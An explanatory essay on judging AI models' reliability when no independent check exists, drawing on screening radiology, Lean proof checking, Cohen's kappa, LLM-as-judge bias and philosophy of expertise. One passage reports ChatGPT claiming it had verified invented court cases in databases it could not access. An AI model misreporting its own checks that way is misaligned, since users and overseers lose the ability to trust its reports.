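# Whether an AI model's judgement can be trusted when nothing independent can settle a dispute

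## What an independent check does, and where there is none

People usually test whether an AI model's judgement can be trusted by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This is impossible when there is no list of right answers, no experiment that would decide between two rival answers, and no authority that both sides accept. The difficulty is part of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, which Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. Medical researchers have faced a version of it for much longer, because doctors also disagree and often have no conclusive test.

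Suppose two radiologists read the same mammogram. One sees a worrying shadow, and the other thinks it is normal tissue. They can talk it over or ask a third colleague, but they will still have only opinions about an image. A biopsy gives them an independent check. A pathologist examines a small piece of tissue from the spot under a microscope, and her findings depend on the cells rather than on what either radiologist thought of the shadow.

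Such disagreements are routine. In Norway's national screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and score it from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to call the woman back for tests. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in the programme. The tests confirmed 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of them (23%) one radiologist had scored the mammogram as normal. Another 911 women were diagnosed with cancer in the two years between screenings. For 735 of them, both radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal, though some of those tumours will have grown after the scan.

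Follow-up of this kind settles the single case. Over many cases, it also shows how often each radiologist is right, which helps others decide how far to rely on her. Without follow-up, neither is possible. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study with this problem. The study compared commercial AI software with radiologists on X-rays of dogs and cats, but had no surgical findings, pathology or long-term outcomes to check the readings against. It instead took the majority opinion of the readers as the truth, with fewer than six radiologists per case on average. It also counted the software's own reading among the votes, so the software helped set the standard it was judged by.

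### Judges, referees and answer keys

A *judge* is a person or model, such as the radiologists or the veterinary software, that gives a verdict on a question or on someone else's answer. A *referee* is a check that is independent of the disputing judges and whose result they have reason to accept. An *answer key* is the list of answers that graders treat as correct when marking other answers.

A referee must be independent, and both sides must have reason to accept its verdict. A coin toss is independent of the two radiologists, but neither has any reason to accept it. A colleague with excellent credentials may still lack independence. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not. Those who could see it appeared to copy some of the first reader's decisions to call women back. Because the copied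 decisions looked like confirmation, those cases skipped the arbitration that the programme reserved for disagreements.

The strictest independent checks are done by computer. Programmers run code against test cases. In Huyen's example, a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers has failed if it does not return 5 for 15 and 20. Mathematicians have proof checkers, programs that check a proof written in a formal language and reject it if any step does not follow. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had made it with Claude, an AI model from his employer, Anthropic. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without any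 paper that a human could read.

No panel of mathematicians could have refereed that proof by reading it. Yet a day later a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also checked that Mathlib's formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, a check no proof checker can do.

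Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's core and in other checkers. The usual safeguard is to run several checkers and hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner's own checker, one of those that passed the Riemann proof, also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, which is about as good as proof checking gets. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared, written in ordinary prose. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. But somebody still has to judge whether a problem reported in a prose proof is a real gap.

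Outside mathematics and software, the independent check is more often a later outcome (the patient falls ill or stays well, the bridge stands), an instrument such as a thermometer or a blood test, or an expert whom both sides accept. A biopsy combines the last two, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and Carney, 2015) compared pathologists' readings of single slides with a group of experts' consensus diagnoses. Overall agreement was 75.3%, highest for invasive cancer and lower for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The researchers deliberately picked hard specimens, so everyday error rates are probably lower. Still, the biopsy settles the radiologists' dispute only because pathologists are much better at recognising an invasive cancer in tissue than anyone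 is at recognising it from a shadow on a scan.

Many answer keys rest on experts alone. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) write in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most medical conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers often ask a panel to decide who has the disease. The panel's mistakes then become part of the answer key. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, points out that such mistakes can make a model look either worse or better than it is. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in some group of patients, a model will lose marks for finding the missed cases and will look accurate if it repeats the doctors' bias.

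### Three ways to lack a referee

Sometimes a dispute has an answer that nobody can reach yet. Suppose a laboratory has two plans for a longer-lasting battery and money for only one. Whether the first plan would work is a matter of fact, but until someone carries it out, judges can only assess how promising it looks. Even afterwards, the laboratory can't fully compare the two plans, because it learns nothing about the one it turned down. The Riemann hypothesis was in a similar position for 167 years, with a definite answer that nobody could reach.

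In other cases people know how to get the answer, but it would come too late or cost too much. Anyone alive in 2070 could check a forecast that a pension fund will still be solvent that year by looking at the accounts, but the trustees have to set contributions now. An engineer could learn exactly what load a bridge will bear by loading it until it collapses, but that would be too expensive, so engineers rely on calculation and on tests of smaller pieces.

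The hardest cases are those in which people dispute whether there is a single right answer at all. A hospital might have one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, one younger and the other first to arrive. Moral realists think the question of who should get the bed can have a correct answer, even if everybody is mistaken about it. Others think the answer depends on the attitudes or conventions of the people asking, or that no answer is correct. If the realists are right, the question is a little like the battery plan, except that nobody can name an experiment that would settle it. If they are wrong, it is unclear what it would mean for a judge of such questions to be accurate. A law or a vote can usefully decide what the hospital does, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about what the hospital ought to do.

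How a judgement can be checked depends on which of these gaps one faces. A laboratory can record its judges' verdicts on the plan it funds and score them when the results come in. A forecaster can build up a record on questions that resolve within months, though it is unclear how well that record indicates accuracy about 2070. No later result can settle who should get the intensive-care bed. Many real decisions combine all three gaps. Whether a country should build a new nuclear power station, for example, depends on engineering that nobody has tried at the site, energy prices decades away, and what the living owe to people who will inherit the waste.

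### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Anyone can measure how well judges agree, even when no independent check is available. Agreement measures *reliability*, which is how consistently judges repeat each other's verdicts, or their own on a second reading. *Validity* means that the verdicts are right. Poor reliability is evidence of poor validity, because if two judges contradict each other on a yes-or-no question that has an answer, one of them must be wrong. Good reliability does not show that the verdicts are valid, because judges can agree on a wrong answer.

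A judge that always prefers the first of two answers gives the same verdicts on every run, but those verdicts have nothing to do with what the answers say. Some real models are also consistent but biased by position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language models as judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.95. Yet the rates at which they picked the first answer were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from half, respectively.

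Even as a measure of reliability, the plain *agreement rate*, the share of questions on which two judges give the same verdict, can mislead. Two radiologists who wave nearly every scan through will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they look at the scans. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

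Suppose two readers each call 90% of scans normal. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "normal" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scans and both would say "abnormal" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Out of 200 scans, each reader flags 20 as abnormal, and they have only 5 of these in common, compared with the 2 expected by chance.

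The result depends on the definition of chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several. In the simplest, each reader tosses a fair coin, so expected agreement is 50% and the same two readers score 0.70. Cohen's definition uses how often each reader actually gives each answer, which makes it stricter when nearly every case is normal, as in screening. The Norwegian counts imply that the two radiologists agreed on 92.6% of examinations. If both flagged scans equally often, their kappa was about 0.40.

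Kappa measures reliability, and a high value does not establish validity. Two readers who agree on every case have a kappa of 1, even if they miss the same tumours. Kappa measures validity only when one of the two "judges" is an answer key, and only to the extent that the key is correct. Agreement can still carry information, but measuring how much requires an independent check. Follow-up tests found cancer in 21% of the Norwegian women called back after both radiologists had flagged the mammogram, compared with 8% of those whom only one had flagged.

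### Language models as graders

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers first adjust it until it predicts huge quantities of existing text well. They then train it further, using sample answers, ratings and other methods, to follow instructions and answer questions. To produce an answer, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

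The same model can also grade answers. The operator gives it a question, one or two answers and a criterion, and asks for a score or a preference, often with reasons. If the operator also supplies an answer key, the model mostly has to compare. Otherwise it is one more judge, and it produces its verdict by the same process as any other text it writes. Huyen explains that this kind of grading is attractive because it is fast and cheap and needs no key. A person may have to read a whole book to assess a summary of it, while a model takes seconds. It is less clear what the scores mean. Huyen found three software tools that all grade "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer sticks to the material supplied with it, but one scores it from 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third asks for yes or no. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that models often conflate separate criteria, such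 as fluency and relevance, so a high mark for one may partly reward the other. The measured accuracy of model grading varies a good deal with the model and the task.

On problems like the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians can accept 17 million lines that nobody has read, because a proof checker can verify them. This matters because people also ask AI models which research to fund, how a company should respond to a competitor, or whether to take a job abroad, and no proof checker exists for those questions. Many people turn to a second model instead. In a June 2026 survey by Databox (2026), which sells business-analytics software, 37% of business users said they verified an AI answer by putting the same question to a different AI. Only 23% said they went back to the source data and recalculated, although the data could have settled questions about a company's own figures.

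Business leaders in the UK do the same, according to GWI research described in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In that research, 56% of the leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. In those cases, some kind of independent check exposed the error after the decision. The figure would not include bad advice on questions that no outcome ever settles.

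## Why a judge cannot certify itself

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask the same model whether it is sure, or ask a different one. Philosophers were arguing about checks like these long before computers existed, though mostly about people and their senses. Their arguments start from different premises and do not all prove the same thing.

### Hobbes's arbitrator

In *Part I: Of Man*, the opening part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes reasoning as adding and subtracting the consequences of names, and he points out that even experts can get a sum wrong. So when two people disagree about an account, neither can settle the matter by appealing to his own reasoning, since the other disputes that reasoning. They have to agree to accept the verdict of "some Arbitrator, or Judge", or they will either come to blows or leave the question open. Nor does an account become correct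 "because a great many men have unanimously approved it".

Hobbes is scathing about people who demand that "right Reason" decide a dispute but mean only their own reason. He compares them to a card player who, after the trump suit has been set, insists on using as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

This rules out letting either disputant serve as the standard, but it gives little evidence of how good the arbitrator is. Two companies could agree in advance to accept a language model's reading of their contract. The verdict would then end their quarrel even if the model had misread the contract. That may be enough for people who mainly want the quarrel to stop, but someone who wants to know what the contract means also needs a reason to think the model reads contracts well.

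### The problem of the criterion

The natural way to supply such a reason is to show that the arbitrator uses a good method. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic, recorded a difficulty with this long before Hobbes. He probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). He belonged to the Pyrrhonists, who tried to suspend judgement by finding an equally good argument against every argument.

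*Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion* (Sankey, 2011) traces how Sextus builds the problem up, starting with perception. If things look one way to humans and another way to animals, humans can't decide who sees them correctly, because they are a party to the dispute and so need a judge themselves. The same holds when two people see a thing differently. To decide between them, someone needs a criterion, a standard for telling true impressions from false ones. If that criterion is challenged, its defender can offer a proof, but then somebody has to judge whether the proof is sound, and that also takes a criterion.

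The defender then has three bad options. He can defend the criterion by appealing to it, which is circular. He can appeal to another criterion, which will need its own defence, and so on without end. Or he can assume the criterion, in which case his opponent can equally well assume a different one. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists these among five "modes" that lead to suspension of judgement. The other two are unresolved disagreement and the relativity of appearances to the observer.

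Suppose the laboratory with two battery plans asks a language model to choose, and the model prefers the plan with the better-understood chemistry. When the director asks why that should count for so much, the model gives a plausible explanation of how such projects usually fail. The director was already unsure whether to trust the model's judgement of battery plans, and now she has to decide whether to trust its judgement of why battery projects fail. She could have a second model assess the explanation, but she would then need a reason to trust that model. Mahran (2026) argues more generally in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that certifying an AI evaluator's limits takes a sharper evaluator with the same problem, so the regress has "no privileged end point".

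Sextus therefore adds to Hobbes's argument by showing that replacing a disputant with an outsider does not remove the problem, because people can question the outsider's standard just as they questioned the disputants'. But his argument also applies to biopsies and proof checkers. Breitner's guarantee that his proof checker never accepts a false proof is itself a formal proof, which some checker had to check. Mathematicians accept the Riemann proof anyway, since nobody in the dispute seriously doubts all of the checkers at once. Sextus would say they have merely stopped asking why the checkers should be trusted. If so, any reason to trust a language model less than a proof checker must come from something other than his argument.

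### Several copies of the same newspaper

Part of the difference is that only some checks could have given a different result. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether someone can justify a translation by looking the word up in a dictionary that exists only in their imagination. He thinks not, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in Hauptli, *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*). People do check one memory against another, as when a traveller unsure when his train leaves tries to picture the page of the timetable, but the picture helps only if it is itself correct. Without something independent to appeal to, Wittgenstein thinks, the traveller is like a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that its report is true.

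Wittgenstein made this comparison while writing about private sensations, but it also applies to ranking experts. So does another from a few pages later in *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays a hand on top of his head to prove it. The gesture doesn't show his height, because his hand would be level with the top of his head however tall he was.

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes how a US judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, although it had no access to any. Its reply was not evidence that the cases existed, because ChatGPT could give the same reply just as easily if they did not.

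A second copy of the newspaper does have some use. It can show that the first copy had no misprint, or that the reader did not misread the headline. Asking a model the same question again is useful in the same limited way. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a repeat can expose an answer that depended on an unlucky pick, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### The experimenter's regress

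The sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists face the same circularity when they build an instrument to look for something whose existence is in dispute. To know whether the instrument works, they need to know whether it should detect anything, which is the question they built it to answer. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts.

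In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. His detector was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a ton, hung in a vacuum, with sensors that recorded its vibrations. A gravitational wave should make the cylinder vibrate very slightly, but so do heat and passing traffic. Weber therefore looked for pulses that appeared at the same moment in two detectors roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and he reported many. Several other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by about 1975 nearly all physicists in the field had rejected his claim.

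But the other groups' results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. A working detector registers gravitational waves when strong enough waves reach it, and registers none otherwise. So physicists couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether such waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*. It does not arise for an ordinary thermometer, because everyone already knows roughly what it should read in boiling water.

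Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute. They disagreed widely about whose experiment was any good, and some of their reasons, such as an experimenter's personality or the prestige of his university, had little to do with the equipment. Collins concluded that logic and data alone had not ended the dispute. Physicists came to agree about which detectors to trust, and in doing so they also came to agree about the waves.

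Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of physics, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good reasons. They had calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, and their way of processing the data picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might differ in shape from the test pulses and that his method would catch them, so critics also ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. A programming error had also created false coincidences in some of Weber's data. He had reported simultaneous pulses in his own detector and another laboratory's, but the two recordings were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. Franklin did not think any one of these points was decisive, but he thought that together they made it reasonable to reject the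 claim.

Collins replied that calibrating with a test pulse works only if the pulse affects the detector much as the real signal would. The critics' pulses pushed electrically on one end of the cylinder, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Most physicists thought the difference was unimportant, and they may well have been right, but this was a judgement about the phenomenon in dispute. By agreeing to calibrate this way, Weber accepted an assumption that did much to decide the matter against him. Collins also objected that Franklin worked from published papers, which make the reasons look tidier than they did to the people who had to decide at the time.

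Each seems right about part of this. Calibration does carry the assumption that Collins describes. The time-zone mistake doesn't. Nobody needs an opinion about gravitational waves to see that pulses four hours apart are not simultaneous, and a method that finds coincidences in such data will find them anywhere. Franklin's case is strongest where the critics used evidence that both sides had to accept whatever they thought about the waves. (In 2015 physicists did detect gravitational waves, using far more sensitive instruments. The waves were much too weak for Weber's cylinders to have registered.)

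*Golem.AI* (Blunt, 2025) applies the regress to AI systems that make decisions. Suppose a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions and then tests whether it matches other past decisions. A high score shows that the model decides as the officers did, prejudices included. If the bank instead wants a model that decides better than its officers, it needs another way to tell which departures from their decisions are improvements and which are errors. Blunt considers training the model on the decisions of unusually careful officers, but notes that the bank would then have to assume that careful officers decide better.

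A bank has some independent check on its lending decisions because it eventually learns which borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Sentencing and hiring offer even less of a check, and Blunt thinks that people there can only fall back on public scrutiny and democratic oversight. Those may be the right way to decide who makes the decision. But as with Hobbes's arbitrator, people can have good reason to abide by the verdict without having much reason to think it correct.

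An operator can also apply Franklin's remedy to an AI model by planting known mistakes in a set of business plans and counting how many the model finds. A model that finds none is a poor judge of business plans. If it finds most of them, the operator still faces Collins's question of how closely the planted mistakes resemble the ones people make without noticing.

### Doctors, pretenders and rival experts

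Weber's critics could build their own detectors, but a patient choosing between two doctors has no comparable way to check them. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. He concludes that only another doctor could, because the two differ in what they know about health and disease, and an examiner would have to test them on that.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the modern version, in which a layperson, or "novice", hears two experts contradict each other. One expert can assess another by comparing the other's opinions with her own. A novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth using. Goldman asks whether he can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other, and lists five places where he might find it:

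- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including degrees and other credentials
- signs that an expert has an interest or a bias in the matter
- the experts' track records

A novice often can't follow the experts' arguments, but he can watch how their debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving them unanswered, that is some evidence about who knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. It is often easier to find out whether an expert has an interest in the outcome. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those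 sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks that track records may be the best source, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Almost nobody in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that the rest of us don't, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. The novice can then extend some trust to the people whom that expert trained or vouches for.

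### Why a follower adds nothing

Agreement among experts needs more care, since they may be repeating one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so each disciple is right exactly as often as he is. But Goldman uses probabilities to prove that a novice who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more by hearing from the disciples.

Let H be some claim, and let X be an expert who believes it. How strongly X's belief supports H depends on this ratio:

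P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If X would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the ratio is 4. A novice who started at even odds should now think H four times as likely to be true as false. When a second person, Y, also turns out to believe H, the novice multiplies by another ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

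A disciple agrees with the guru every time, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the novice's odds stay at four to one. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right (0.8 / 0.8). Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement helps only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. For that, Y must either have a separate way of learning the facts or have examined X's reasons critically enough to have had a chance of catching a mistake. The screening radiologists who could see their colleague's decision seem sometimes to have copied it, which reduced their chance of catching a mistake.

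The same calculation applies to a judge's opinion of itself. If a model endorses its own answers equally often when they are right and when they are wrong, the ratio is again 1 and its endorsement is no evidence that an answer is right. If it endorses its right answers more often, its endorsement is some evidence. Nobody can learn which kind of model they have by asking it, so someone has to compare its endorsements with answers whose correctness they can establish another way.

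### Whether novices can use the five sources

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's sources are the right ones to consult and that people do consult them. He denies that they can help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust, because using them well already takes expertise.

A novice can easily learn that most climate scientists agree with one another. But critics of the consensus reply that the scientists are guilty of groupthink, and Goldman himself argues that copied agreement is worth nothing as evidence. So the novice has to judge whether climate scientists depend on one another too much. All scientists rightly depend heavily on colleagues' results, and the right amount varies from field to field, so it takes someone who knows the field to tell when there is too much.

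Levy finds similar trouble elsewhere on the list. Professional sceptics are often better debaters than the scientists. Both sides can produce people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of being in it for the money. A track record can also be hard to interpret. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Experts still dispute what the Covid lockdowns achieved, so a novice can hardly judge experts by their predictions about them. Levy concludes that these kinds of evidence let people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. People who start out trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust in the same way and feel just as careful.

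Levy's argument does not really apply to the eclipse, because a novice can use a track record without any expertise when the result is plain to everyone. Levy admits that such cases exist, but adds that these disputes tend not to last because people can settle them. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of them. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Novices can identify experts when later events settle the dispute, but otherwise they mostly fall back on whatever trust they already had.

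### When the expert is a chatbot

Magnus examines how well our usual ways of assessing a source work when the source is a chatbot, and most of his findings are discouraging. His own list of these methods draws on earlier work on Wikipedia and overlaps with Goldman's.

Readers judge knowledge partly by style. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because it is hard to learn the language without learning some of the content, so style is a reasonable, if weak, sign of a person's knowledge. A language model can learn a physicist's style from its training text whether or not its physics is right. This undermines the evidence from arguments, where Goldman already distrusted smoothness. A novice can still notice when a model leaves an objection unanswered, but this seldom happens because models can produce a reply to almost anything.

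Checking whether answers agree works no better. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once. That may be too pessimistic about different models, which do sometimes disagree. But a novice who wants to treat their agreement as evidence needs to know how far they make the same mistakes, and that is harder for a novice to find out about chatbots than about climate scientists.

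Magnus now looks least convincing on credentials. He argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of what people write but no model of the world they write about. He was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023. Chatbots can now search a database and open a court decision before citing it, and Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do that has earned some standing in mathematics, whatever goes on inside it. But it earned that standing where a referee could check its work, and it is unclear how much of it should carry over to a question about an intensive-care bed.

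Magnus has no heading for interests and bias, but this source of evidence is still partly available. A model is not paid, but the company that built it has products to sell and may prefer answers that please its customers. Users can usually find out which company that is, but they are much less likely to find out how its interests affected the training.

The remaining source of evidence is a track record. People often test a source on the part of a subject they know and then trust it on the rest. Magnus explains that this works for human experts because it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the tester's did. When he asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, it did fairly well. It then gave bad answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention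 by that name. A philosopher who tested it on inductive risk would have wrongly trusted its answers about the thesis. Developers also keep changing their models, so one version's record may not apply to the next. Even so, a track record is the only one of Goldman's five sources that gives a novice much help in judging a model, and it helps only on questions that something eventually settles.

### The reply from perception and memory

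An argument by the American philosopher William Alston, in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) and *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), seems to show that all this is too much to require. Suppose a woman wants to prove that her eyesight is reliable. She lists the occasions on which she seemed to see a bus and there was a bus. But she knows there was a bus only because she looked, touched it, or heard somebody say so, and each time she used her senses. Memory has the same problem, since anyone who checks a memory against a diary must remember whose diary it is and what the words mean. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. The woman's premises don't state her conclusion, so she hasn't committed a simple logical fallacy, but she can accept them only by already relying on the senses she is trying to prove reliable. Alston examined other attempts to show that perception is reliable and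 found none that worked.

If people may trust a judge only after something wholly independent has certified it, they may trust no one, neither a chatbot nor a pathologist with a microscope.

This reply succeeds against the demand for complete independence. Roderick Chisholm, who did most to revive Sextus's problem in the twentieth century, reached a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that he saw only three responses. We can start from particular things we think we know and work out a criterion from them, start from a criterion and use it to decide what we know, or give up on both. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, including the sceptic's. He preferred to start from particular cases because this at least lets people make progress. A doctor who tests a model on fifty cases whose diagnosis she is sure of is doing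 what Chisholm recommends, although she, like anyone else, couldn't defend her starting point to Sextus.

It doesn't follow that every judge deserves as much trust as people give their eyes. A fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable, and she may well get the answer she wants. Alston saw this danger, and suggested that it is reasonable to keep using ways of forming beliefs that are firmly established in society, unless they produce too many contradictions or clash with better-established ones. He also gave extra credit for what he called self-support. Perception, for example, lets people predict what they will perceive next and act on it. Someone who sees a wall ahead and keeps walking will usually feel herself bump into it. This check is still circular, because feeling the bump is also perception, but the prediction could easily have failed.

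On Alston's terms, a language model has a weaker claim to trust than perception does. The public has used chatbots only since late 2022, and the models have changed a great deal in that time. Nobody can stop using perception and memory while waiting for a better justification, but a hospital can decide not to ask a model who should get a bed. Where a model's answers lead to results people can see, they can come to trust it through practices they already accept, with little need for Alston's argument.

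The case of the bed is more awkward because nothing independent would confirm the hospital ethics committee's verdict either. Anyone who dismisses the model's verdict for that reason should explain why the committee's is worth more. The committee can be held responsible, and it belongs to a long-established practice of moral argument. Those are good reasons to let it decide, but they are not obviously evidence that it is accurate.

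Because the model learned about ethics from an enormous amount of human writing, its judgement may deserve some of whatever trust human moral judgement deserves. This is plausible when its verdict matches what thoughtful people already think, but then it is close to being one of Goldman's followers, and its agreement gives those people little reason to be more confident. If it disagrees with them, its training on human writing doesn't show whether it is wrong or has identified something they missed, perhaps by applying their own principles more thoroughly than they do.

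## What agreement between judges can and cannot show

When two judges disagree about a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. An outsider can see this without knowing the subject. To learn more from agreement, he has to assume something about how judges make mistakes. Statisticians have a standard assumption that lets them estimate each judge's accuracy without an answer key, but they can't tell from the judges' answers alone whether it is true.

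### Counting the possible scorecards

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out what an outsider can learn without such an assumption. Its simplest example is a test of ten questions, each with the right answer "a" or "b". A judge's scorecard is three numbers: how many questions have the right answer "a", how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the "b" questions it got right. Before anyone looks at the judge's answers, 286 scorecards are possible.

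Now suppose the judge answered "a" four times and "b" six times. From zero to four of its "a" answers could be right, which gives five possibilities, and from zero to six of its "b" answers, which gives seven. That makes 5 × 7 = 35 possible scorecards. There are no others, because these two numbers also determine how many questions have "a" as the correct answer. For example, if three of the judge's "a" answers and one of its "b" answers were right, the other five "b" answers should have been "a", so exactly eight questions must have "a" as the correct answer.

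The count rules out most of the scorecards without anyone reading the questions. But the remaining 35 include a perfect score and a score of zero, so we can't infer anything about one judge's overall accuracy from its totals.

A second judge can change that. Suppose it answered "a" seven times. The two judges must have given different answers to at least three questions, and only one of them can have been right on each. Together they have at most 17 right answers out of 20, so they can't both have scored nine or more. If the operator requires nine out of ten, this sets off an alarm. If the judges had instead given the same ten answers, they would have the same score, but it could be anything from zero to ten, so no standard, however strict, would set off the alarm.

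If two judges agree on a share A of the questions, their average accuracy can be at most (1 + A) / 2. On questions with two possible answers, it must be at least (1 − A) / 2. As agreement rises to 100%, the upper limit rises to 100% and the lower limit falls to 0%.

Corrada-Emmanuel designed the alarm for language models that grade other models. He tried it on 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a public collection for testing such graders, with GPT-4 as one grader and a vote among MT-Bench's creators as the other. Each could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie. GPT-4 preferred the second answer 18 times, and the creators did so 10 times. He reports that, whatever the right answers were, for at least one of the three verdicts, at least one grader must have been right in no more than 46% of the cases where that verdict was correct.

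This figure appears to be a mistake. The individual verdicts he lists are compatible with an answer key of seven "first" verdicts, fifteen "second" verdicts and three ties. Under that key, neither grader falls below 60% for any type of verdict, so they did not disagree enough to trigger an alarm set at 50%. The reasoning behind the alarm is still sound.

Even a correct alarm shows only that at least one judge is below the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains that an alarm can't show which one, and that the absence of an alarm never shows that the judges are good. He also suggests treating a proposed answer key as another judge. If two models trigger no alarm together but adding the key triggers one, the key may be wrong. If the models and the key all contain the same mistakes, there will be no alarm.

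The same arithmetic applies to answer keys that rest on human experts. The experts who graded MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time, so two typical experts can't be right more than about 90% of the time on average, and they may be right much less often. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that scientists who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy.

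### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A limit of this kind is often too loose to be useful. Doctors have long wanted to estimate how often each of them is wrong, including when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

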